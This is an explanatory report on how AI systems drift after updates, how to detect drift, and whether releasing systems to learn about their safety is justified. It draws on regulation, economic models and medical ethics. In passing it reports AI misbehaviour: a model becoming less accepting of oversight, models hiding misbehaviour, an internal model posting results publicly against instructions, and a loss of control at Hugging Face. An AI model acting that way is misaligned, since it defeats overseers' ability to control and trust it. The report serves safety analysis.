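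In August 2025, a benchmark recorded about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour from a GPT-5 endpoint in conversations with a delusional user. When Kirgis and colleagues reran 14 of the same scenarios on the same endpoint in October, helpful behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour by a similar margin. Different teams ran the two tests, which could explain some of the difference. But GPT-4o's results stayed about the same, so a change in the GPT-5 endpoint is the more likely explanation.

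#### Changed instructions and added components

A product can change even if the model does not. In March and April 2026, users complained that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes around the model:

| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Users found the agent less intelligent |
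| Old reasoning deleted from sessions idle for over an hour, then repeatedly by mistake | March 26 to April 10 | The agent became forgetful and repetitive |
| New instruction limiting the length of its messages | April 16 to 20 | Scores fell 3 percent on one evaluation |

Anthropic had tested the length instruction for several weeks without seeing a decline, which showed up only in a broader set of evaluations. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests and use by Anthropic's own staff did not catch the deletion bug, partly because it affected only sessions left idle and then resumed.

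The same kinds of change can affect safety as well as quality. Three times in 2025, versions of xAI's chatbot Grok with altered instructions reached users on X, according to a 2025 study by Chauvin and colleagues. xAI blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

Changing how much a model reasons can also change its behaviour. Kaplan trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its behaviour looked no worse than after training on correct advice alone, even when three quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, it behaved worse as the harmful share rose. A few hundred tokens of reasoning were enough to hide most of the effect, so a move from high to medium effort may matter little. However, an operator who turns reasoning off to save money could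 expose tendencies that the developer's tests never showed. The experiment covers only two small models with deliberately harmful training, so its results may not hold for larger models.

Filters, standing instructions and other components can make a product safer or less safe than its underlying model. Kirgis and colleagues compared ChatGPT's website with OpenAI's endpoints for evaluating the same models. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the endpoint as on the website, and referred users to help one-fortieth as often. GPT-5 showed more harmful behaviour on the website, though the difference was smaller. The study had only 14 conversations for each combination, but it shows why researchers cannot assume that a test through an endpoint gives a cautious estimate of how the public product behaves.

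### How much old evidence survives a change

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) looks for a middle course between discarding all earlier evidence after a change and counting it in full. It uses conservative Bayesian inference, which assumes the worst prior that fits the assessor's stated beliefs.

In their example, a self-driving car has completed many winter scenarios without a failure, and the assessor wants to show that it fails in at most one in 1,000 summer scenarios. Let *X* be its failure rate in winter and *Y* its failure rate in summer. The assessor holds three beliefs:

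- with 80 percent confidence, *X* is at most 1 in 10,000;
- with 80 percent confidence, *Y* is at most 1 in 10,000;
- with 90 percent confidence, *Y* is no higher than *X*.

The last belief is the "no worse than the existing system" assumption, and it is what connects the two seasons. After *m* winter and *n* summer scenarios without a failure, each possible pair of rates counts in proportion to its prior probability times

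(1 − *X*)ᵐ(1 − *Y*)ⁿ

which is the chance that a car with those rates would produce this record. The confidence in the claim is the share of the total that comes from pairs where *Y* is at most 1 in 1,000. The theorem takes the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with the three beliefs would give.

With 200 summer scenarios, the paper puts this confidence at 84.4 percent without winter evidence and at about 89.9 percent with 1,000 winter scenarios. It concludes that 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones, so each winter scenario is worth roughly an eighth of a summer one. Adding more winter scenarios raises the confidence by less and less.

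A simple prior shows why. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the car fails once in 10,000 scenarios in both seasons, and a 10 percent chance that it fails slightly more than once in 1,000 in both. In the remaining 10 percent, it fails only slightly more than once in 10,000 in winter but slightly more than once in 1,000 in summer. This prior fits all three beliefs. With *r* = 0.999/0.9999, the confidence in the claim is

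0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1*r*ᵐ⁺ⁿ + 0.1*r*ⁿ)

A long, clean winter record makes it unlikely that the car is bad in both seasons, so the middle term shrinks towards zero. But it does nothing to rule out a car that is bad only in summer. With 200 summer scenarios, confidence is 82.7 percent without winter evidence, 87.2 percent with 1,000 winter scenarios, and never more than 90.5 percent, however long the winter record is.

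These figures are lower than the published ones for the same evidence, although the prior satisfies every stated belief, so the published figures cannot be the guaranteed minimum. The paper omits its proof, and the exchange rate of 1,000 for 120 needs checking before anyone relies on it. The broader conclusion, that old evidence has some value but cannot replace testing in the new conditions, does not depend on the exact rate.

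The result depends heavily on the belief that summer is no worse than winter. If the assessor were only 80 percent confident of this, the whole 20 percent chance of a bad summer rate could apply to cars that did well in winter, and no amount of winter evidence could then raise the guaranteed confidence.

If the belief is wrong, the old record makes the assessor more confident in a false claim. Suppose the car fails, on average, once in every 500 summer scenarios. It still has a 67 percent chance of completing 200 without a failure, after which an assessor using the paper's method would be about 90 percent confident that the car meets the requirement. Running the 120 summer scenarios that the assessor skipped would have had a 21 percent chance of revealing a failure.

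Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues support the belief by noting that difficult scenarios make up 9 percent of summer driving and 14 percent of winter driving. These figures help, but the car might handle rain well and low sun badly. Someone has to check which conditions are difficult for the car, as well as how often difficult conditions occur.

The theorem covers a change of conditions with the same car, and the paper leaves software updates to future work. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues had earlier studied how the failure history of an old system can serve as evidence for the reliability of a replacement that engineers believe to be better. For language models, that belief is hard to defend without new tests, because changing a model for one purpose can alter its other behavior. Research that Kaplan reviews found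 that training a model to write insecure code made it misbehave on unrelated questions, and that even harmless training data can weaken a model's safety training.

### Detecting drift when correct answers are scarce

Hospitals and developers can often detect a change before they know whether it has caused harm. The easiest check is to compare current inputs with those used in testing. A hospital can look for changes in its patients' ages, diagnoses and laboratory results without knowing which of the system's predictions were right. This detects covariate shift but can miss concept drift, where the same inputs now need different answers. It can also flag changes that don't affect performance.

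An outsider can check whether a model has changed by repeatedly sending it the same request. In a 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities that the model assigned to possible first words or word fragments of its reply. These probabilities vary slightly even when the model hasn't changed, so the researchers compared their averages over many replies from before and after a given time. They then randomly reshuffled the replies between the two periods to see how large a difference chance alone would produce. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of extra training. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year per model at GPT-4.1's prices.

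Most providers do not reveal these probabilities, so in the 2026 study Chauvin and colleagues looked for prompts on which two possible first words are almost exactly tied. At the lowest randomness setting, the model alternates between the two words. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, and the model then always gives the same word. Both methods work without a known correct answer, but they can't show whether the new version is better, worse or just different.

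To measure how a change to a model affects its safety-related behaviour, Kaplan asks it a fixed set of questions before and after the change and has another AI model grade the replies. He first compares two sets of replies from the same model. The difference should be zero, so any difference he finds shows how much of an apparent change could be noise. He then trains the model on known amounts of harmful advice to learn how small a change the method can detect. The grader need not be perfect, because errors it makes equally often before and after the change cancel out, unless the new version behaves badly in a way the grader cannot detect.

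Averages can also hide drift. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, Kaplan found that the overall score did not change, although the model had become clearly more self-interested and less willing to accept oversight. Similarly, a medical tool could get worse for one group of patients while its overall accuracy stays the same.

Someone still has to establish the correct answers for a sample of cases to learn whether real failures have become more common. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 2 to 6 percent, they need to check about 370 cases from before the change and as many from after it. For the same chance of detecting a rise from 2 to 3 percent, they need about 3,800 from each period. A hospital could save effort by continuously running the checks that take little work and having doctors review cases when one of those checks raises an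 alarm. Doctors would also review a small random sample at all times to catch concept drift. The hospital has to set the alarms carefully, because a daily check with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would raise about 18 false alarms a year.

A review cited by Dolin and colleagues found that only 9 percent of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA included a plan for surveillance after release.

### Rules for when to test again

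If every update required a new approval, manufacturers would have a reason to leave known faults in place. To address this, the FDA allows them to submit a *predetermined change control plan*, and it issued final guidance on these plans in August 2025. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects they could have (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). Once the FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make the covered changes without a new marketing application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The guidance also explains when a change still requires a new application. For instance, the maker of a tool that reads scans could plan to retrain it on images from a new scanner and commit in advance to the accuracy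 that the new version must reach.

Under Article 43 of the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system that undergoes a *substantial modification* needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements. Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose for which it was assessed. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider specified in advance do not count as substantial modifications.

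Both approaches make developers think about changes early and say what would count as success, but they work best for changes whose effects are easy to predict. Anthropic considered its instruction about message length safe to release after weeks of testing, and OpenAI thought the same of the update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. Under the EU's definition, a provider may have to test a change thoroughly just to learn whether it affects compliance and so legally requires a new assessment. A more practical rule is to run a fixed set of tests after every change, and a full evaluation if any result changes by more than chance would explain. Anthropic has adopted part of this rule for Claude Code. It now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes the standing instructions, and introduces riskier changes gradually.

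These rules apply when a system changes, but not when only its users do. If millions of people start asking an unmodified chatbot whether their chest pain is an emergency, its developer may have no duty to test it again. A hospital that begins to treat sicker patients may likewise have no duty to retest its sepsis alarm. Developers and hospitals therefore need to decide in advance which changes in use, such as a doubling in the share of emergencies, will prompt a new test.

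## The case for and against releasing a system to learn whether it is safe

Even a developer that retests after every change will eventually run out of evidence it can gather without real use. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) describes the circular problem this creates. To be confident that a self-driving car is safe, its developer needs far more driving than tests can supply, so it has to deploy the car. But it cannot justify deploying the car without that confidence.

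Koopman and Wagner imagine a generous test programme, with 10 billion simulated miles, 100 million miles of recorded road data to feed the simulations, and 10 million miles of road tests to check them. An event that happens once in 100 million miles has a 37 percent chance of not appearing in the recorded data. If there are 50 kinds of such event, about 18 will be missing, and one of those 18 will occur roughly every 5.5 million miles. A car that handles them badly could be much more dangerous than it appeared in testing.

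### Positive trust balance

Koopman and Wagner's remedy, which they call "positive trust balance", lowers the confidence a developer needs at release and asks for more afterwards. The evidence must make it reasonable to *expect* that the car will be safe enough, even if a bad outcome remains possible. The developer then has to reduce the remaining uncertainty during use. There are four conditions:

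- **Validation.** The developer does as much analysis, simulation and testing as is practicable.
- **Engineering rigour.** It follows established standards for conventional software and avoids known bad practices, such as training a model on the data meant for checking its safety.
- **Feedback.** It monitors the cars closely and responds to every incident, including near misses, without waiting for a clear trend in crashes.
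- **Safety culture.** It does not set low standards at release on the grounds that later updates will fix the faults.

Under these conditions, a developer that suspects its car is unacceptably dangerous cannot release it and wait for fatal crashes to confirm the suspicion. Even a small pilot needs evidence that the car will probably be safe enough at that scale.

Outsiders can inspect test results and engineering records but will find it harder to judge a company's culture. A developer's promise to learn from feedback is also about its future conduct, and the developer makes it when it most wants permission to release.

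Salako and Muhammad describe a more formal approach called "confidence bootstrapping". The developer starts with a little driving and allows more as the record of safe driving raises a cautious estimate of the chance that the next stretch will be free of failures. Littlewood and Strigini's formula shows why short stretches help. After 99 days without a failure, at a constant level of use, a system has a 99 percent chance of getting through the next day but only a 50 percent chance of getting through the next 99. On the first day there is no record, so the decision to start depends on evidence from tests.

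### The argument for learning by use

*Learning by use* means finding out how safe a system is by letting it act in the real world. The argument for it has three premises:

1. Some risks show only in use.
2. Delay has costs, because people go without the system's benefits.
3. People can notice harm and stop it in time.

If all three are true, release can be better than waiting, even if nobody is sure that the system is safe.

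Suppose a system would yield 1 unit of benefit a month for 12 months. There is a 10 percent chance that it has a hidden flaw, which would cause 20 units of harm every month. Waiting all year yields 0. If use reveals the flaw and the developer withdraws the system after two months, the expected value of release is

0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 2 × (1 − 20) = +7

If nobody can stop the harm, it is

12 − 0.1 × 12 × 20 = −12

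The two cases differ only in whether the harm can be stopped. Release is worthwhile if the developer can end the harm within about 5.7 months. If the harm will either end after two months or continue all year, release is worthwhile only if the chance of it ending after two months is at least 63 percent.

A developer that receives all the benefit but bears only a tenth of the unstoppable harm expects a net gain of 12 − 2.4 = 9.6 units, so it releases the system. It also has little reason to invest in monitoring, because being able to end the harm after two months is worth only 1 unit to the developer, compared with 19 to society.

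### Why four models disagree

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND modelled how waiting for nearly perfect self-driving cars would affect the number of lives saved. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of their 500 scenarios. In one, cars that are 10 percent safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020. They become about 90 percent safer by 2035 and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators keep the cars off the market until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, and the cars save 580,000 lives by 2070. Early release saved more lives in the long run in every scenario, and in the short run in most of them.

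Kalra and Groves assumed that the cars were safer than human drivers at release and that more driving would improve them faster. Koopman and Wagner point out that Kalra and Groves treated the cars' safety at release as perfectly known. That leaves out the circular problem. Kalra said that nobody yet had an accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety. RAND disclosed that her spouse was the president of a self-driving vehicle company, and said that this had no influence on the report.

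Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, treats the danger itself as uncertain. His model has two periods. In the first, a regulator allows a share *x* of all possible use. If the AI is harmful, the chance that this becomes known by the end of the period is also *x*. If μ is the initial probability that the AI is harmful and no harm appears, the probability falls to

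μ(1 − *x*) / [μ(1 − *x*) + 1 − μ]

Starting from 10 percent, half of full use without any sign of harm would lower it to 5.3 percent.

Let *b* be the benefit of full use in each period, *d* the harm if the AI is harmful, and μ the probability that it is harmful. If the regulator learns nothing from use, use is worthwhile only if μ is below *b*/*d*. If the regulator learns from the first period, can reverse its decision, and cares equally about both periods, the limit rises to 2*b*/(*b* + *d*). With a benefit of 1 and a harm of 20, the limit rises from 5 percent to about 9.5 percent. A regulator may therefore accept an expected loss in the first period because of what it will learn for the second.

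If use cannot be reversed, the regulator has to be more careful. With the same numbers, full use in the first period is best only if μ is below about 2.6 percent. At 5 percent, half of full use is best, and above about 6 percent, it is best not to use the system in that period. These figures follow from the payoffs in Gans's model, although some formulas printed in the January 2024 text do not match those payoffs.

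Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, recommend gradual adoption. In their model, a new technology may turn out to be disastrous, and some of the industries that have adopted it by then will be unable to switch back. As long as no disaster occurs, the probability μ that one is coming falls at the rate

dμ/d*t* = −λμ(1 − μ)

where λ is how quickly a disaster would tend to arrive if one were coming. The equation does not include the amount of use, so society learns just as fast if nobody adopts the technology.

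Their numerical example starts with a 20 percent chance of a disaster, which would take 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without one, the probability falls to about 8 percent. Half of the industries using the technology could not switch back, and the harm in each would be one to five times the value of its output. The best path takes about 40 years to reach full adoption, or almost 60 if the technology improves faster. Faster improvement calls for slower adoption because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and because a short delay matters less when the benefits are growing quickly.

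Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption about learning by saying that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is in full use. That is plausible for cyberattacks, which testers can study in a simulated network, but much less plausible for harm that depends on how people behave. If no school used chatbots for 20 years, nobody would learn much about what chatbots do to pupils. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption may help people learn, or may increase the risk, and leave both possibilities to future work.

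In Gans's model, if release can be reversed, learning by use is a reason to release sooner, while learning in a laboratory does not affect the timing. If release cannot be reversed, either kind of learning gives an optimistic regulator a reason to start more slowly. Learning by use can also lead a pessimistic regulator to allow some use it would otherwise forbid.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a trial with a limited number of users, after which the regulator approves the system or withdraws it. If κ is the number of users that would make an answer certain, a trial with *n* users produces an answer with probability

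(*n*/κ)^α

where α is between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5, a trial with 1 percent of κ has a 10 percent chance of producing an answer, and one with 25 percent of κ has a 50 percent chance. The first users teach the most, so when full release looks too risky, a small trial is still worth running.

That assumption suits common problems better than rare ones. The chance of seeing a very rare failure initially rises almost in proportion to the number of users, so a trial with a tenth of the users takes about ten times as long to reveal one. The smaller trial then mostly spreads the same harm over a longer time, although fewer people are exposed between the first failure and the developer's response.

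Guerreiro and colleagues also conclude that if release cannot be reversed, the regulator should allow it only if the immediate expected benefits exceed the expected harm. They model this case by giving the second period no weight, so learning has no value. Gans keeps the second period, so in his model a partial release can still be worthwhile, because the information it produces can protect people not yet exposed.

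The 12-month example shows how much these assumptions matter. The table applies the central assumption of each model to the same system:

| Assumption | Closest model | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows that the system has no flaw | RAND | +12 |
| Two months of study without use would reveal a flaw | Acemoglu and Lensman | +9 |
| Two months of use by a tenth of the users would reveal a flaw | Guerreiro and colleagues | +8.8 |
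| Two months of full use would reveal a flaw, and the developer could withdraw the system | Gans, reversible case | +7 |
| Nobody can undo full release | Gans, irreversible case | −12 |

The models therefore differ mainly in their assumptions about how people discover harm and whether they can undo it. The ranking also depends on how long it takes to get an answer. Study without use is better than immediate full release only if it takes less than about 4.2 months. If the trial had a tenth of the users and therefore needed 20 months, the year would end without an answer and the expected value would be −1.2.

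*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) considers learning both by using a technology, which is risky because use cannot be undone, and by waiting, which delays the benefits. It recommends a limit on use that regulators adjust as they learn, and shows that this approach is robust when regulators do not know how a company learns or what it wants. It leaves open where the limit should be and who should set it.

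### Do some risks show only in use?

Some risks appear only after release, as the rotavirus vaccine's rare side effect did. But there are fewer of these than developers may claim, as the cases of Epic's sepsis model and the over-agreeable GPT-4o update show. A developer that wants to release a system to learn about a risk should therefore name that risk and explain why no test or simulation would reveal it.

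The case for learning through release is strongest for risks that depend on how people adapt. Gans argues that researchers can find the direct effects of AI in a laboratory, but not what happens once many people change their behaviour. For example, generative AI could demotivate students by making their work harder to assess, but over time it could also give them new, personalised ways to learn. A short experiment might detect only the first effect.

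However, a risk that laboratory tests cannot reveal may also go unnoticed in use, and in the 12-month example an unnoticed flaw is as bad as one that can't be stopped. A slight rise in heart attacks among a chatbot's users, for instance, would probably go unnoticed.

### What delay costs

Delay prolongs harm if the system would replace something dangerous. RAND notes that more than 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016. If self-driving cars covered 1 percent of the miles and were 10 percent more dangerous than human drivers, they would cause about 37 extra deaths a year. If they were ten times as dangerous, they would cause about 3,300, but people would soon notice. A modest mistake in judging the cars' safety would therefore cause relatively few extra deaths if developers corrected it before the cars became common.

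For a new language model, the cost of delay is usually smaller than its total benefit, because people can keep using the previous model. Suppose that in the 12-month example people already have a system that yields 0.8 units a month, so the new one adds only 0.2. Even if the developer withdraws a flawed system after two months, the expected value of release is now

0.9 × 12 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 2 × (0.2 − 20) = −1.8

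The new system would have to add at least 0.36 units a month to justify the same risk. Developers who argue that delay is harmful should therefore compare the new model with what people already have.

Releasing a system can also delay wider use of the technology. Kalra warned that a backlash after a crash could halt the whole industry, even if the car involved was relatively safe. California's freeway ban had a similar but milder effect, leading Waymo to suspend freeway rides across the country.

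### Can people stop the harm in time?

OpenAI began withdrawing the GPT-4o update within days, but the problems with Epic's model and with many new drugs took years to discover. Only OpenAI's response would be fast enough in the 12-month example.

Even a quick response may come too late to undo what a system has done. In July 2026, OpenAI described an internal model that had posted a result on a public website, despite instructions to share it only inside the company. OpenAI soon withdrew the post, but other people had already built on the result. Little harm came of it, but a dangerous result could be as hard to take back as published model weights.

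Someone must also want to stop the harm. If the developer in the example paid for less than a twentieth of the harm, it would profit from keeping a flawed system in use even after discovering the flaw. Guerreiro and colleagues add that developers may be more optimistic than the rest of society. Such a developer may release a system too early, even if it expects to pay for all the harm, because it expects little harm. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore want the regulator to decide how large the trial is and what happens after it.

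### When one failure is unacceptable

If the flaw causes all its harm in a single catastrophe, withdrawing the system afterwards only prevents a repetition. The developer would learn of the flaw through the failure it needed to avoid. This is the opposite of Christiano's low-stakes setting, in which little can go wrong before developers have time to correct the system.

A developer also learns little from a period of use without a catastrophe. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a system is dangerous, and that a dangerous system has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each month. After a year without one, the probability that the system is dangerous has fallen only to about 9 percent, and the developer has exposed everyone to the risk for that year.

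Releasing such a system could still be right if its benefits were large enough and the chance of a catastrophe small enough. But the developer would have to justify that risk with the evidence it already had, without counting on release to reveal the danger in time.

### What near misses can teach

Defenders of learning by use can reply that serious failures often give warning. A car may brake just in time many times before it hits someone, and each near miss shows a fault that engineers can fix. Koopman and Wagner argue that if near misses are much more common than accidents, developers can gain confidence faster than losses occur. They point to aviation, where companies act on near misses and breakdowns in procedure without waiting for a crash.

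Suppose an AI agent would cause one disaster per 100 million tasks on average, and 100 near misses for every disaster. Over 3 million tasks, the chance of at least one near miss is 95 percent, while the chance of a disaster is only 3 percent. The developer would therefore very probably get a warning before a disaster.

That calculation assumes someone recognises every near miss. If people recognise only one in 50, there are two recognised near misses for every disaster, and the chance of a warning before the first disaster falls from 99 to 67 percent. A model that hides its misbehaviour could lower that chance further. The law may not help, since California's law usually does not require developers to report near misses.

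The developer also has to find the right cause and fix it, which Waymo failed to do after its cars entered construction zones in May 2026.

Some disasters give no warning. Suppose these make up a fifth of the risk, and the developer fully fixes every fault that causes a near miss. Near misses fall to zero, but a fifth of the original risk remains, and the developer could easily conclude that the system is safe. Near misses are therefore most useful for failures that engineers understand well enough to predict the early signs. A model that behaves well until it has an opportunity to do serious damage may show no such signs.

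The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was partly a near miss, because the same loss of control could have done much more damage elsewhere. OpenAI learned from it, but the harm fell on Hugging Face, which had no part in the decision to run the test.

### Iterative deployment

OpenAI has made learning from use a general policy, which it calls *iterative deployment* and explains in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company used to expect artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly whatever people can, to arrive in a sudden jump. In that case, developers should practise by treating today's systems with more caution than they seem to need, which is how OpenAI explains its decision to withhold GPT-2 at first. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and argues that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety" because each system can teach developers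 how to make the next one safe.

In an interview quoted by Guerreiro and colleagues, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the risks real but said that the only way to address them properly is "to ship product and learn".

OpenAI has some evidence for the policy. About two years after it began giving outside developers access to its models in June 2020, it reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most, and that existing tests had limitations. It drew a similar lesson in July 2026 from internal use of a model that worked on tasks for long periods. After building new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It had seen no serious evasion in the several weeks since it restored access.

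These accounts come from a company that profits from releasing models, but they are credible evidence that real use reveals problems that tests miss. They are weaker evidence for *public* release, because in the 2026 case, limited use by OpenAI's own staff was enough to reveal the problems.

The policy also depends on gradual progress in the abilities that matter. OpenAI's models may improve steadily on average but still gain a particular dangerous ability quickly. In the UK government's hardest cyber test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while the later GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. Defenders would have learned little from experience with the first model about attacks that only the second could carry out.

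The best-known criticism of relying on iteration is *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, a 2022 essay by John Wentworth. In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong and try again. Wentworth expects humanity to survive if that works for AI, so he thinks that if AI kills everyone, it will probably be because people could not see the problem or did not get another try. He concludes that anyone who wants to reduce the risk of extinction should focus on situations where iteration fails.

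This is a good argument about where safety researchers should put their effort, but it does not show how likely iteration is to fail. Even if developers have only one chance to get a critical step right, they could still learn a great deal beforehand from mistakes with weaker systems. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* explores this possibility by asking whether developers could start with a fairly powerful AI that accepts correction in familiar situations and carefully work towards one that accepts it everywhere. Its author still thinks trying to build a superintelligence of this kind would be reckless and would probably fail.

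Much therefore depends on how well lessons carry over from one model to the next. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) studies a related choice: whether to pause development to learn about safety now or later, when models are stronger. In its analysis, safety knowledge reduces the danger, but some of it may become obsolete as AI advances. Waiting is better only if both stronger models make safety research more productive and early lessons would have become obsolete. If lessons keep their value and research is equally productive throughout, learning first is best. This complicates OpenAI's case, because the more today's lessons apply to the next system, the stronger the reason to learn them before building it.

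OpenAI accepts that iterative deployment has limits, and says a future model's risks may be unacceptable even given its benefits. It might then test the model in a secure setting, give it only to trusted users, or release tools the model has developed rather than the model itself. OpenAI makes these decisions using its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it evaluates models before deployment. So for the most dangerous models, its own policy depends on tests before release to show when learning from use is too risky.

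## Who bears the risk while a system is being learned about

Testing before release costs the developer money and time. It also delays help to people who would have benefited from the system, such as a patient whose emergency a triage model would have caught. Releasing a system while its behavior is still uncertain shifts much of the risk to users and to bystanders who never agreed to bear it, such as a pedestrian in front of a driverless car or a company whose servers an AI agent breaks into.

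Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million conversations, and checking a test conversation costs $1. For $3 million, the developer could check 3 million conversations and would expect to find about three dangerous answers before anyone could act on them. After release, at 100 million conversations a day, the public would have 3 million conversations in about 43 minutes. If the developer skipped the test, it would save $3 million, but about three people would receive dangerous advice in that time, and the developer would find out only if someone noticed.

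Philip Koopman gives an extreme example of this incentive in *The Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Governance Problem* (2022). The head of a self-driving car company must demonstrate a driverless car on public roads by the end of December, or investors will close the company and its head will lose about $1 billion in shares. The head estimates a one in six chance that someone gets hurt, and expects to settle with any victim for a few million dollars. If a settlement costs $6 million, the expected cost of the demonstration is only $1 million. As long as the company could survive a crash, cancelling would be the better financial choice only if a settlement cost more than $6 billion.

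### Release as an experiment on people

Some ethicists argue that releasing a system in order to learn about it is an experiment, and that the people exposed deserve the protections that medical research gives its subjects. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of using it to judge its benefits and risks. He derives 16 conditions for introducing such a technology from four principles of medical ethics:

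| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoid harm | Use other reasonable ways of learning first; monitor risks while protecting privacy; be able and willing to adapt or stop; contain risks; scale up deliberately; stay flexible and avoid lock-in; do not undermine resilience |
| Do good | Have reason to expect social benefits; make clear who is responsible for what |
| Respect autonomy | Inform the subjects; obtain approval from democratically legitimate bodies; let subjects influence the experiment; let them withdraw |
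| Be just | Exclude vulnerable people, protect them further or make sure they particularly benefit; distribute hazards and benefits fairly; make harm reversible or compensate for it |

The list does not require every affected person to consent. Van de Poel gives three reasons for not adopting this rule from medicine. A developer often cannot identify everyone whom a technology will affect. Even if it could, any one person could block the technology, however much it would benefit everyone else. In a city of 100,000 people who each independently had a 99.99 percent chance of agreeing, the chance of unanimous agreement would be about 1 in 22,000. Finally, the information people would need to decide may not exist yet.

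Van de Poel therefore replaces individual consent with collective approval, and adds the conditions on influence, withdrawal and fairness so that a majority cannot simply sacrifice a few people. California's Department of Motor Vehicles comes close to being such a body for driverless cars. By contrast, the US framework for early government access to language models explicitly creates no licensing requirement.

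Several releases described earlier would have failed one of the conditions. Epic released its sepsis model, and OpenAI its GPT-4o update, before using all the other reasonable ways of learning, for example. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot stop the experiment afterwards. However, van de Poel treats the conditions as obligations that stronger moral reasons can override, which is realistic but leaves a developer room to argue that its case is an exception.

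Withdrawal is especially difficult with generative AI. In *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* (Issues in Science and Technology), Linnet Taylor points out that companies are building it into the basic layers of software, where people can hardly avoid it. Taylor also objects that much regulation makes individuals responsible for using AI safely when they are the subjects of the experiment.

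#### Three principles for testing in public

Millar and Heppner (2023), in *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, propose a shorter list. Their main example is the death of Elaine Herzberg, who was hit by an Uber test car while crossing a road in Arizona in 2018. The car was a Volvo, and Uber had switched off its built-in collision detection and emergency braking, saying it did so to reduce the potential for erratic behaviour. Uber's software detected Herzberg but did not recognise her as a pedestrian, and the distracted safety driver braked too late. The chief research officer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety thought Volvo's system might have prevented her death. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, while Uber faced no charges.

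Millar and Heppner borrow three principles from medical research:

- **Informed consent.** People must know that they are part of an experiment, what it is for and what its foreseeable risks are, and must have a real chance to opt out. A typical user agreement does not achieve this.
- **Standard of care.** Doctors may not withhold a proven treatment in order to test a new one. In the same way, a company should leave proven safety features on while it tests new ones.
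- **Adverse event reporting.** Developers should report harms robustly. Industry standards could use the reports to halt a test once harm passes an agreed threshold, and the public could learn about side effects from them.

Consent is the hardest of the three to apply. Herzberg could not have opted out of Uber's test except by staying off the road, so van de Poel's collective approval suits bystanders better. The standard of care would have protected her without requiring her consent. Developers of language models can also apply it by keeping the previous model's safeguards in place until the new ones have proved at least as good.

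Millar and Heppner do not ask for randomised trials or onerous testing before release, which makes their proposal easier to adopt. But the proposal would not have caught the fault in Epic's sepsis model. The model removed no existing safeguard, and hospitals would have struggled to recognise it as harmful.

### Don't ordinary products also reveal defects in use?

A developer can reply that every product has some defects that appear only in use. Manufacturers recall cars and toasters, and few people would call their customers experimental subjects. *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics* accepts part of this reply, since it describes being experimental as a matter of degree that applies even to a new bridge. Van de Poel does not consider a bridge of a known design experimental. Nuclear power is no longer experimental in some respects because it has been in use for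 more than 50 years, but those years provide little evidence about storing its waste for 10,000 years.

The reply works when a new system closely resembles one that people have used for years. A toaster can fail in a limited number of ways, and engineers have seen most of them. The reply is much weaker for the first model that can operate a user's computer, because experience with earlier chatbots is little help in predicting what it might delete or send.

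A developer also cannot combine this reply with the argument for learning by use. If it asks to release a system because only real use can show whether the system is safe, it admits that it lacks the experience to judge the risks, which makes the technology experimental by van de Poel's definition.

Ordinary products also differ in who carries the risk. A faulty toaster mostly endangers its buyer, who chose it and benefits from it, but cars also endanger people who did not choose them, so many countries require drivers to carry insurance for the harm they do to others. Comparing AI systems to ordinary products therefore does not excuse developers from protecting bystanders.

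### What the EU requires

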